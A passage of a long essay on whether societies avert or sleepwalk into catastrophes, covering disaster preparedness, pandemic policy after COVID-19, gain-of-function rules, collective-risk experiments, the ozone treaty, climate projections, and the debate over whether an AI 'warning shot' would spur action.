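With the usual 95% margin of error on the reduction in damage, that estimate ranges from about $3 to $27. It is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. But even $3 would be a good return. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

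The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief before the 1988 election, but only 5 cents before the 2004 election. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because of criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The criticism focused on failures to help victims afterwards, so the government learned from those disasters to react better.

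Shortsightedness may not be the whole explanation. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. They might also reward spending on preparedness if they received the money directly, for instance to raise their houses above flood level, but the estimate for such payments is too imprecise to tell.

Living through a disaster doesn't seem to be enough to make people more willing to pay for preparedness. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that Americans in places with many disasters were no more willing to pay for it than people elsewhere. They blame a lack of information about the benefits, not a lack of experience, according to Washington University in St. Louis's news service (WashU, 2021). If they are right, a government might gain more support by explaining what preparedness saves than by waiting for another disaster to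 persuade people.

### How long people stay worried

American flood insurance sales are an unusually clear record of how long a disaster affects people's behaviour. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a federal programme. The price doesn't go up after a flood, so a rise in sales probably means people have become more worried. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) followed sales across the United States over 18 years and 643 floods, each serious enough for the president to declare a disaster.

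Gallagher found that after a flood, the number of flood insurance policies in the affected communities rose by up to 9%. The increase then shrank steadily and after nine years was indistinguishable from zero. If a town flooded again, sales rose and fell in the same way. Towns that had stayed dry but received the same local television news had an increase about a third as large. Other research on American floods and hurricanes has found rises of about 7% that disappeared within three to five years.

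Most of these towns had public flood maps and decades of records, so residents learned little from one more flood that they could not have looked up. Gallagher considers two explanations for the decline. People may forget, or those who remember may move away and newcomers may take account only of floods since they arrived. Insurance sales fell back faster in towns with growing populations, which suggests that migration is part of the cause. A town can therefore become less prepared even if nobody who lived through the flood has forgotten it. Dropping the insurance can be reasonable, however, because the programme charges most homeowners 30% to 40% more than their expected losses.

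People who rely on recent experience will usually be unprepared for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 61% chance that the next one will come within nine years of the last, while people are still paying attention. If the yearly chance is 1%, the figure is below 9%. Gallagher proposes selling insurance policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that people who buy them while frightened stay insured after they have calmed down.

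### Taiwan and South Korea

Some governments have responded to one disaster by preparing nationally for the next. In 2003, SARS spread through Taiwan's hospitals, and the authorities sealed more than a thousand people inside one in Taipei. The next year, Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, when China had reported only a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, Taiwanese officials began boarding planes from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. They activated a central epidemic command on 20 January 2020, the day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. Within a week they had linked travel records to the national health insurance database, so that doctors could see which patients had been to an affected area. Seven people died of COVID-19 in Taiwan in 2020, and there was no national lockdown.

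South Korea learned from its 2015 outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus related to the one that causes Covid-19. A traveller returned from the Middle East with the virus and visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, and for weeks the government refused to name the hospitals involved. Parliament later gave investigators wider powers to trace infected people through phone and bank card records, and the government created a fast route for approving new tests in an emergency. Officials used that route in 2020. On 27 January they asked companies to develop a Covid-19 test, and they approved one about a week later, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. South Korea contained a large outbreak that spring without a national lockdown. About 900 people died of Covid-19 there in 2020, and the death rate was about one-sixtieth of Britain's.

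Both countries had other advantages, including early border controls and a public used to wearing masks. New Zealand also did well in 2020, although it had hardly any experience of SARS. Canada is a better test of whether a bad experience is enough to prepare a country for the next one. SARS killed 44 people there, mostly around Toronto, and Canada founded a national public health agency in response. But its early-warning system for foreign outbreaks had stopped issuing alerts by 2019, and more than 15,000 Canadians died of COVID-19 in 2020.

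Taiwan kept its preparations working for 17 years, much longer than a flood affects insurance sales. This may be because its command centre had staff, legal powers and regular duties, which didn't depend on how worried the public was. But Taiwan had prepared mainly to keep a virus out and trace its spread. When a large outbreak began there in May 2021, only about 1% of the population had received a dose of vaccine.

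### What governments did after COVID-19

In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls a legally binding instrument. By December 2026 it bound no country, because countries could not sign or ratify it until they had finished an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the vaccines and treatments that companies developed from them. The annex was due at the WHO's assembly in May 2026. Even as the WHO's director-general warned that the next pandemic was "a matter of when, not if," negotiators asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

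The main dispute is about what countries get in return for sharing pathogen sequences. Rich countries want researchers and companies to be able to use the sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that they would then have no way to make companies share the resulting vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September 2026 some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published in November, gives May 2027 as the new target, more than seven years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

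Members had more success revising the existing International Health Regulations. The changes took effect in September 2025 and created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the changes. On his first day back in office, President Trump had ordered the country to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

Governments have promised much more money than they have provided. In 2021 the White House published a plan to spend about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. Congress cut some $30 billion for this purpose from a large spending bill and did not grant a request for about $88 billion the following year. It did create a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, but according to press reports the office had almost no staff by mid-2025. In 2022, the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries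 needed roughly $10 billion more a year in international funding to prepare. A new Pandemic Fund had raised about $2 billion in total by mid-2023 and has paid for better laboratories and disease surveillance in dozens of countries.

The United States also cut back vaccine development it had already funded. Researchers can design an mRNA vaccine within days of reading a virus's genetic sequence, and some of the first COVID-19 vaccines used this technology. In 2025 the health department cancelled an award to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine and began winding down 22 other mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The department argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper respiratory infections, and put money into older methods instead. Even if those methods work, they generally take longer to produce a vaccine.

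### Rules on dangerous research

The clearest move towards prevention concerns *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or contagious, often to learn how it might evolve. The American government stopped funding some of this work in 2014, after an outcry over experiments with bird flu, but later lifted the moratorium. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at home or abroad. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it bars the kind of bird flu experiment that caused the outcry and any revival of the 1918 influenza virus.

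The government started acting before it published the full policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists notices from May and June 2025, including one on terminating or suspending such research. Work that might turn out to be dangerous can still receive funding after an independent board reviews it, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), and agencies had 120 days to explain how they would apply the policy. Privately funded research is largely outside the policy. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, quotes the policy as stating that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such work.

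Experts disagree about whether the policy makes the country safer. ASM (2026), an association of microbiologists, argues that the policy defines the forbidden research so broadly that it will make future outbreaks harder to deal with. One of its officers, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, said the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead. If the critics are right, the United States has lowered the risk of a laboratory accident partly by weakening its defences against natural epidemics.

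Other safeguards were also incomplete in late 2026. Since October, a national standard has called on companies that make DNA to order to catch sequences that could do something dangerous, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the guidance on how to do this had not appeared eleven days before the deadline. NIH proposed new safety rules for all research with hazardous biological material and took public comments on the draft until 19 October.

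### Why the alarm faded

Forgetting is a poor explanation for why COVID-19 led to so little preparation for the next pandemic. Almost every adult remembered COVID-19, and Congress was already refusing to fund preparedness while people were still dying of the disease.

Sandberg raised a different problem in 2020, predicting that people would be reluctant to repeat physical distancing whether or not it worked. They would blame their leaders for wrecking the economy, either for nothing if distancing failed or over hype if it succeeded and led them to underestimate the virus. Preparation has the same problem because most epidemics are much smaller than the worst case, so a government that plans properly will usually appear to have overdone it.

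Later explanations of the public's apathy concentrate on mood. People may be sick of the subject, as many British voters became sick of Brexit. Preparation is also dull, since improving ventilation makes a less exciting story than hunting terrorists. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that Americans responded more strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001 than to global warming partly because Osama bin Laden gave them a villain. This could explain why gain-of-function research received so much attention. Many Americans suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which would give them someone to blame in a way that a badly ventilated classroom does not. There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations.

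Sandberg wanted hard-to-ignore monuments to the dead and to people such as Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor who raised an early alarm. Taiwan's experience suggests that an institution with work to do is a better reminder than a monument. By the end of 2026, COVID-19 had led to new rules and some better surveillance, but to little of the expensive, lasting preparation that a worse pandemic would require.

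### Would people waste an AI warning shot?

Some people who work on the dangers of advanced AI hoped that an early, limited AI disaster would make governments take the risk seriously. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in that field, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022, written as So8res) that COVID-19 had already tested this hope and that governments had failed the test.

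He thought restricting gain-of-function research should have been easy, because public money pays for much of it, only a few researchers want to do it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. Yet despite what he called "valiant effort", campaigners had achieved almost nothing on pandemics. AI companies have enormous economic reasons to continue, and the argument that their work could end in catastrophe is more abstract. He thought anyone who expected a warning shot to make governments act wisely had to explain why sensible advisers would have more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

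The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one, so COVID-19 was only one example. Other readers suggested the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-damaging chemicals as better examples. Kaj Sotala remembered Sandberg studying such cases and concluding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them." Chemical weapons are of limited use to modern armies, and industry found good substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals. Nuclear weapons are harder to explain this way, because many governments might have wanted them and few have built them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and could pressure their allies.

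The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that governments may respond to a warning by doing the opposite of what the scientists hoped. One reader pointed out that when physicists told Western governments an atomic bomb was possible, the governments hurried to build one.

Another objection was that governments had not recognised COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories. Officially, the virus had come from animals, so governments had no reason to restrict research. Rob Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting vaccines, which protect people wherever a virus comes from. Oliver Habryka expected people to avoid the lesson of an AI accident in a similar way, by blaming one company's wicked chief executive instead of the technology.

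The most hopeful replies concerned companies. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, said they had never expected a warning shot to work mainly through governments. They hoped it would persuade AI developers to put more effort into safety. The AI incidents of 2026 are a more direct test of that hope than any pandemic can be.

Two readers made quick, rough estimates of how likely a warning shot was to help. Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance of a warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they could get it carried out, and a 5% chance that it would then make the difference between doom and a good future. Together these give about 0.7%. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, but gave an 80% chance that researchers would respond by shifting resources to safety and a 70% chance that this would be enough,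 for a total of less than 5.6%. Larsen thought a warning shot was much less likely than Lifland did, but much more likely to help if it happened.

A reader asked Soares whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his mind. The restrictions took nearly four years, but the American policy of 2026 does much of what he had thought unachievable. His claim that almost nothing had changed is therefore out of date for US federal funding, though it remains largely true of private research and of the rest of the world, since there is still no global ban. He had also complained that governments were not seriously funding the work that would help, and the mRNA cuts have strengthened that complaint.

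The policy came from a new administration that distrusted much of the scientific establishment and was leaving the WHO and cancelling vaccine research at about the same time, so it gives little reason to hope that good advisers will gradually gain influence. A warning can evidently affect policy years later if a political movement adopts it, but the people who gave it can't choose which parts the movement acts on.

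The delay is also a problem, because the policy appeared six and a half years after the WHO declared its emergency. By the overshoot rule, a danger that doubles every year would grow about ninetyfold in that time. Gain-of-function research also fits Sotala's description of things that are easy to ban, because few people outside virology want it. Soares's argument from the easy case to the hard one is weaker now that the United States has partly dealt with the easy case, but this is little evidence of whether governments would restrict a technology that many companies and armies want.

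## Threats that no one can escape alone

Staying at home in 2020 protected the person who did it as well as others. A commenter on *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* raised this point and thought it could explain why most governments had hardly reacted in January and February. Many other precautions mostly benefit people who don't bear the burden of them.

Climate change is the usual example. Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide prevents $100 of harm around the world, and that one country suffers 2% of all climate damage. That country gains $2 from each tonne it cuts. If it considers only itself, it will make only the cuts that cost less than $2 a tonne, although the world would gain from every cut that costs less than $100. Schubert lists this kind of free-riding among his conditions for sleepwalking, and competing AI developers may have similar incentives. But people don't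 always consider only themselves, and they may free-ride less when they are all about to lose a lot.

### A target that six people must reach together

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008) with 30 groups of six students. Each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and they could see what the others had given. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group, and they knew the odds from the start.

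A fair share was €20, or €2 a round. The table compares a student who pays that share in a group that succeeds with one who pays nothing in a group that fails.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Left after paying €20, if the group succeeds | Average left after paying nothing, if the group fails | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
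| 10% | €20 | €36 | none of 10 |

The failures at 10% risk are not evidence of sleepwalking, because those groups were better off keeping their money and taking the risk. At 50%, success and failure were worth the same on average, so only people who disliked risk had a reason to pay. The result at 90% is more interesting because every member of a group gained by succeeding, yet half the groups still failed.

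A student in one of these groups could not know whether paying a fair share of €20 would decide if the group reached €120. If the other five gave exactly €100, paying €20 instead of nothing left the student €16 better off on average. If they gave €120 by themselves, the €20 was wasted. If they gave so little that €20 could not save the group, paying it left the student only €2 worse off on average, since the student would probably have lost the money anyway. Paying therefore made sense even for a student who was fairly pessimistic about the others. Students did badly if many of them hoped that the rest would make up for what they didn't pay. The groups that failed when the risk of loss was 90% fell only slightly short of €120, so their members had paid most of the required amount and then usually lost the money they had left.

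Inequality and communication also affect how much players give. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% game, including some groups whose players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players gave a larger share of their money than the richer ones. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and how they thought the game was going. Committed free-riders ignored these messages, but the other players were less likely to give up when their group fell behind.

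### Knowing where the edge is

Milinski's students knew exactly how much money would save them, but governments rarely know how much effort will prevent a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this uncertainty matters with 400 students in groups of ten.

Players bought poker chips for the group. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

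In some groups, everyone knew that 150 chips would prevent the loss. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If everybody else bought 15, a player who bought none saved €6 but lost €15 from the catastrophe and €0.75 in shared returns. Nobody gained by cheating if the others bought their share, so the players only needed to trust one another to do so. This is a coordination problem, like agreeing which side of the road to drive on. Eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe, and in each of the other two a single player had broken a pledge. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

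Other groups knew only that the necessary number lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A spinning wheel chose the number after they had bought their chips. Once a group had 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the shared return. An expensive chip cost €1 and brought the group €2, but its buyer received only €0.20 of that, so players again did better by free-riding. Nine of the ten groups bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain before the wheel spun, and the tenth reduced the probability only to 93%.

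Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When the players knew they needed 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups bought enough. Governments may therefore be able to cooperate without knowing how bad a disaster would be, if they know what it takes to avoid it.

The players who did not know the threshold also promised more than they delivered. Their groups needed 200 chips to be safe. The players proposed a target of 166 on average, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77. Many of those who proposed less than 200 thought a lower target would be more believable and so persuade others to give more. The players were not completely selfish, since the theory predicted that they would buy nothing. But the most common purchase was exactly ten chips, which cost a player €1 in total.

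In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same two economists varied how uncertain the threshold was. In their model, players can sustain cooperation only if the last expensive chips are worth at least €1 to the people who buy them. When the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips, a chip inside that range is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, so players can sustain cooperation only if w is below about 15.8.

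| Where the threshold lies | Value of one more chip to its buyer | What the groups achieved |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 avoided it for certain; the others had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | one group had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

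The groups behaved much as the model predicts. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 hardly helped them, but going from 20 to 10 helped a lot. This suggests that scientists could learn a great deal about a climate tipping point without making governments more willing to cooperate. The clearest signs of a tipping point may also appear too late for anyone to do much about it.

### What students can show about states

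In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the groups that knew the threshold and those that didn't played under otherwise identical rules, so the difference between their results almost certainly came from what they knew. The players' political opinions are also unlikely to explain what they did, because Barrett and Dannenberg never mentioned climate change to them.

The experiments can't show how often states cooperate. Even for students, five successes in ten groups are consistent with a true success rate of about 20% to 80%. Governments also face much harder decisions. Around 200 of them negotiate about the climate, and the people who would pay for action are often not those who would suffer without it. The players had equal resources and could see at once that a fair share was 15 chips. India and the United States have no such obvious number, because their people differ enormously in wealth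 and past emissions.

But states, unlike the students, can meet year after year, develop cheaper technology and punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg mention two ways governments can turn free-riding back into a problem of coordination. If countries in a treaty refuse to trade certain goods with countries outside it, staying out may cost more than joining. Such trade restrictions helped protect the ozone layer. Common technical standards can have the same effect, because each country gains more from adopting one as others adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg credit such standards with reducing the oil that tankers release into the sea.

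### The ozone layer

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart. The chlorine they released would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays within a few years, and the United States banned most of them in 1978, as did a few other countries. Worldwide production fell for a while, then rose as other uses grew.

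In March 1985, governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about 1999. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. After scientists established the link, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the date forward.

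The United States could support the treaty largely out of self-interest. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency put the benefits at $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost, even if no other country joined. These figures cover many decades and depend on the value the agency put on a life, but the country would still have gained by acting alone if the benefits had been a tenth as large.

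As the commenter objected, CFC controls were "selfishly effective" for the United States. The ozone case is therefore weak evidence that governments will protect everyone against their own interest, but better evidence that they can act on a scientific warning before the harm is obvious to the public, provided that doing so is inexpensive.

Substitutes kept the cost of giving up CFCs low. Spray-can makers could switch to cheap gases such as butane. Refrigerators were harder to change, and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had dropped its search for alternatives around 1980, when new regulations seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986 as they became likely again. American producers then supported international limits, partly because they feared a national law that would bind them but not their European competitors. Britain and France, which also had large exporters, resisted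 strict cuts for longer. Political pressure was therefore partly responsible for the substitutes that helped it succeed.

The treaty also gave reluctant countries reasons to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and Barrett and Dannenberg credit these restrictions with enforcing it. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and later received money to help them do so. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty. Cheating has been rare, but in 2018 scientists noticed unexplained emissions of one CFC. Other researchers traced them largely to eastern China, and they fell sharply after the discovery.

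CFCs remain in the air for decades, so even a successful response works slowly. If countries keep to their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to a scientific assessment that UN agencies released in January 2023. The Antarctic recovery would come 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

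### Climate change

Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they aimed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. But few of them expected to gain by cutting emissions if others did not. Cass Sunstein compared the costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol on ozone with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. That estimate is out of date because clean energy has since become much cheaper, but it helps explain why the United States led the negotiations on ozone and refused to ratify Kyoto.

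Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports how much the world would warm by 2100 under current policies, and how much it would warm if countries also kept their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The table lists the figures from UNEP's five most recent reports.

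| Year of report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.8°C | 2.4–2.6°C |
| 2023 | 3.0°C | 2.5–2.9°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The outlook has improved since 2015, but not since 2022. Small year-to-year changes mean little because UNEP also changes its methods. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of the apparent improvement in 2025 to such a change. According to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026), the projection based on countries' pledges worsened in 2026 because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and UNEP had raised its estimates of past emissions, and new pledges made a negligible difference.

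Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was slightly less than in 2024, but the difference is too small and uncertain to show that emissions have peaked, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but emissions from land use fell enough to offset the increase, partly because wildfires released less.

The gap between policies and pledges also appears to have narrowed, but Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) attributes this to UNEP replacing the American pledge with projections based on American policies. Otherwise there was little overall progress. Climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) posted that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on track usually set targets weaker than the path they were already following.

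Governments have behaved rather like the students who did not know the threshold. They proposed a limit of 1.5°C, made pledges consistent with 2.6°C, and adopted policies consistent with 2.8°C. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg warned that countries might end up emitting more than they had pledged, for the same reason as the students in their experiment. Shortsighted voters and fossil-fuel companies could produce the same result, so the resemblance doesn't prove that uncertainty about thresholds is the main cause. But diplomats chose the 1.5°C limit, and a country that helps push the world slightly past it suffers no sudden loss as a result.

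Carbon dioxide also accumulates, which makes a weak reaction less useful than it was against COVID-19. An epidemic shrinks if people hold R slightly below one, but if countries hold emissions steady, the planet keeps warming by about 0.1°C every five years. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C and at that rate would reach about 2.9°C by 2100, close to UNEP's projection under current policies. To stop warming, countries must cut their net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero.

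### Weak drag, late drag or sleepwalking?

The case for weak drag starts with the slowdown in emissions, which grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016. If they had kept growing at the older rate for another ten years, they would now be about 9% higher. Policy doesn't explain all of the slowdown, since the pandemic and slower industrial growth in China also contributed. But solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts made around the time of the Paris Agreement, and UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), finds evidence that climate policies have real effects. As Schubert would have predicted, a forecaster who extended the trends of 2015 would have expected too much warming.

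Someone who believes in late drag can argue that the real reaction is only starting. Power stations and steelworks last for decades, most countries have had cheap alternatives to fossil fuels for only a few years, and people have only recently begun to feel the harm. UNEP describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. That path would require emissions to fall to 18% below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% below by 2035.

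That is about 6% a year. In 2020, when lockdowns closed much of the world economy, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5%. Current pledges would cut emissions by only 11 to 15% by 2035, or less than 2% a year. Returning to 1.5°C would also require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about eight years of current emissions, and nobody knows whether that is feasible. A late reaction could still prevent a great deal of warming, but some of the damage done before then, such as the melting of ice sheets, may be irreversible.

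The argument for sleepwalking is that governments saw the danger, set their own limit and then failed to keep to it. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* quotes Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, as saying, "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed." Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) also blames governments' repeated failure to cut emissions. The many conferences and reports of the past thirty years don't count against this argument, because governments did not follow them with enough action.

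People may also be getting used to the failure. UNEP used to measure the emissions gap against a path to 1.5°C that assumed cuts from 2020. By that standard, countries' pledges for 2035, on the most generous reading, would leave emissions 25 billion tonnes too high. UNEP now uses a path that starts in 2025 and allows more warming along the way, which reduces the gap to 16 billion tonnes. It had good reason to change, since nobody can cut past emissions, but anyone who compared the two figures without knowing about the change would think the world was catching up.

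The evidence on the 1.5°C limit supports sleepwalking. Weak drag better describes climate policy as a whole, because societies have reduced the danger but not nearly enough to remove it. There is little sign so far of late drag, in which societies push back harder as the danger comes closer. If that were happening, the projections should have improved during the hottest years on record, but they have not changed since 2022, and the world's second-largest emitter has left the agreement.

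Most of the progress has also come where countries had selfish reasons to act. A government that replaces imported gas with solar panels saves money and depends less on its suppliers, whatever other governments do. This supports the commenter's objection but suggests a way round it. Solar power became cheap partly because Germany and a few other countries subsidised it when it was expensive. The subsidies gave manufacturers, mostly in China, the sales they needed to expand and cut their prices. These countries paid a lot for a small cut in their own emissions, but they made it profitable for others to adopt solar power too.

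## What the longer record can show

People can cite the ozone layer as evidence that societies pull back from disaster, or July 1914 as evidence that they sleepwalk into it. More examples wouldn't settle the question, because nobody knows how many cases are left out. To learn how often societies avert disaster, we have to count the disasters they averted as well as the ones they suffered, and averted disasters are hard to count.

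### Counting disasters that did not happen

Suppose that over a century people issue 100 serious warnings. Of these, 60 concern dangers that were never real. The other 40 concern dangers that would end in disaster if nobody acted, and action averts 20 of those disasters. Societies have then averted half of the disasters they really faced. A historian who counted every disaster that did not happen as averted would put the rate at four in five, because that count includes the 60 false alarms.

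The historian can't correct this mistake from the totals alone, because several histories in the table would produce the same 80 quiet outcomes and 20 disasters.

| False alarms among 100 warnings | Real dangers | Dangers that action averted | Share of real dangers averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 75 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

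To find out which row is right, someone has to work out, for each quiet outcome, what would have happened if nobody had acted. People still disagree about that even for Y2K, where the repairs are well documented.

Other successes never get onto the list. An inspector finds a crack in a bridge, the council closes and repairs it, and nobody publishes a warning. If people had dealt with another 40 real dangers in this way, societies would have averted 60 out of 80, or three quarters. Both errors are *selection effects*, distortions that arise because people are more likely to see or count some cases than others. They bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

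The worst disasters can also destroy the evidence. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BCE, the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries, so we know very little about what the palace rulers had feared or tried to prevent. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from how often they have happened will therefore systematically underestimate it.

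### Forecasts that change what happens

Another problem with comparing old forecasts with what happened is that both alarming and reassuring forecasts can be self-defeating, as Schubert warned. Even a sincere forecaster may be unable to give a number that stays true once people hear it.

Suppose a disaster has a 90% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10% chance if people do, and the chance that people act equals the risk forecasters announce. If forecasters announce 90%, people will probably act, and the real risk drops to 18%. If they announce 18%, people will probably do nothing, and the real risk rises to about 76%. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares this to aiming at a target that moves whenever someone fires.

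A commenter replied that forecasters can usually find a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. In this example it is 50%, because people who hear 50% have an even chance of acting, which makes the real risk 50%. Such a forecast always exists if the real risk changes gradually as the announced risk changes, but it may not exist if people respond abruptly. For example, if a government evacuates a coast only when the announced risk is above 30%, the real risk is 10% after any forecast above 30% and 90% after any other forecast. The commenter thinks such cases are unusual, though emergency plans often contain fixed thresholds.

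Even an accurate forecast of 50% leaves out most of what a government needs to know, since forecasters might give the same number for a danger that nobody could do anything about. Unfolding Atlas therefore recommends conditional forecasts, such as 90% if the government does nothing and 10% if it evacuates. Believing these forecasts doesn't make either one false, and the difference between them shows how much evacuating would reduce the risk. Conditional forecasts would also expose hidden assumptions. Two experts may give very different chances of an AI catastrophe only because one expects governments to regulate strictly.

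Conditional forecasts, which give one probability of disaster if people act and another if they don't, would make the historical record easier to score, but scoring it would still be difficult. For each danger, events can test only one of the two probabilities. Forecasts of what happens if nobody acts can be tested only on the dangers that people ignored, and people tend to ignore the warnings they find least convincing. A forecaster whose ignored warnings were mostly false may therefore still have been right about the ones people heeded.

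### A sample of historical crises

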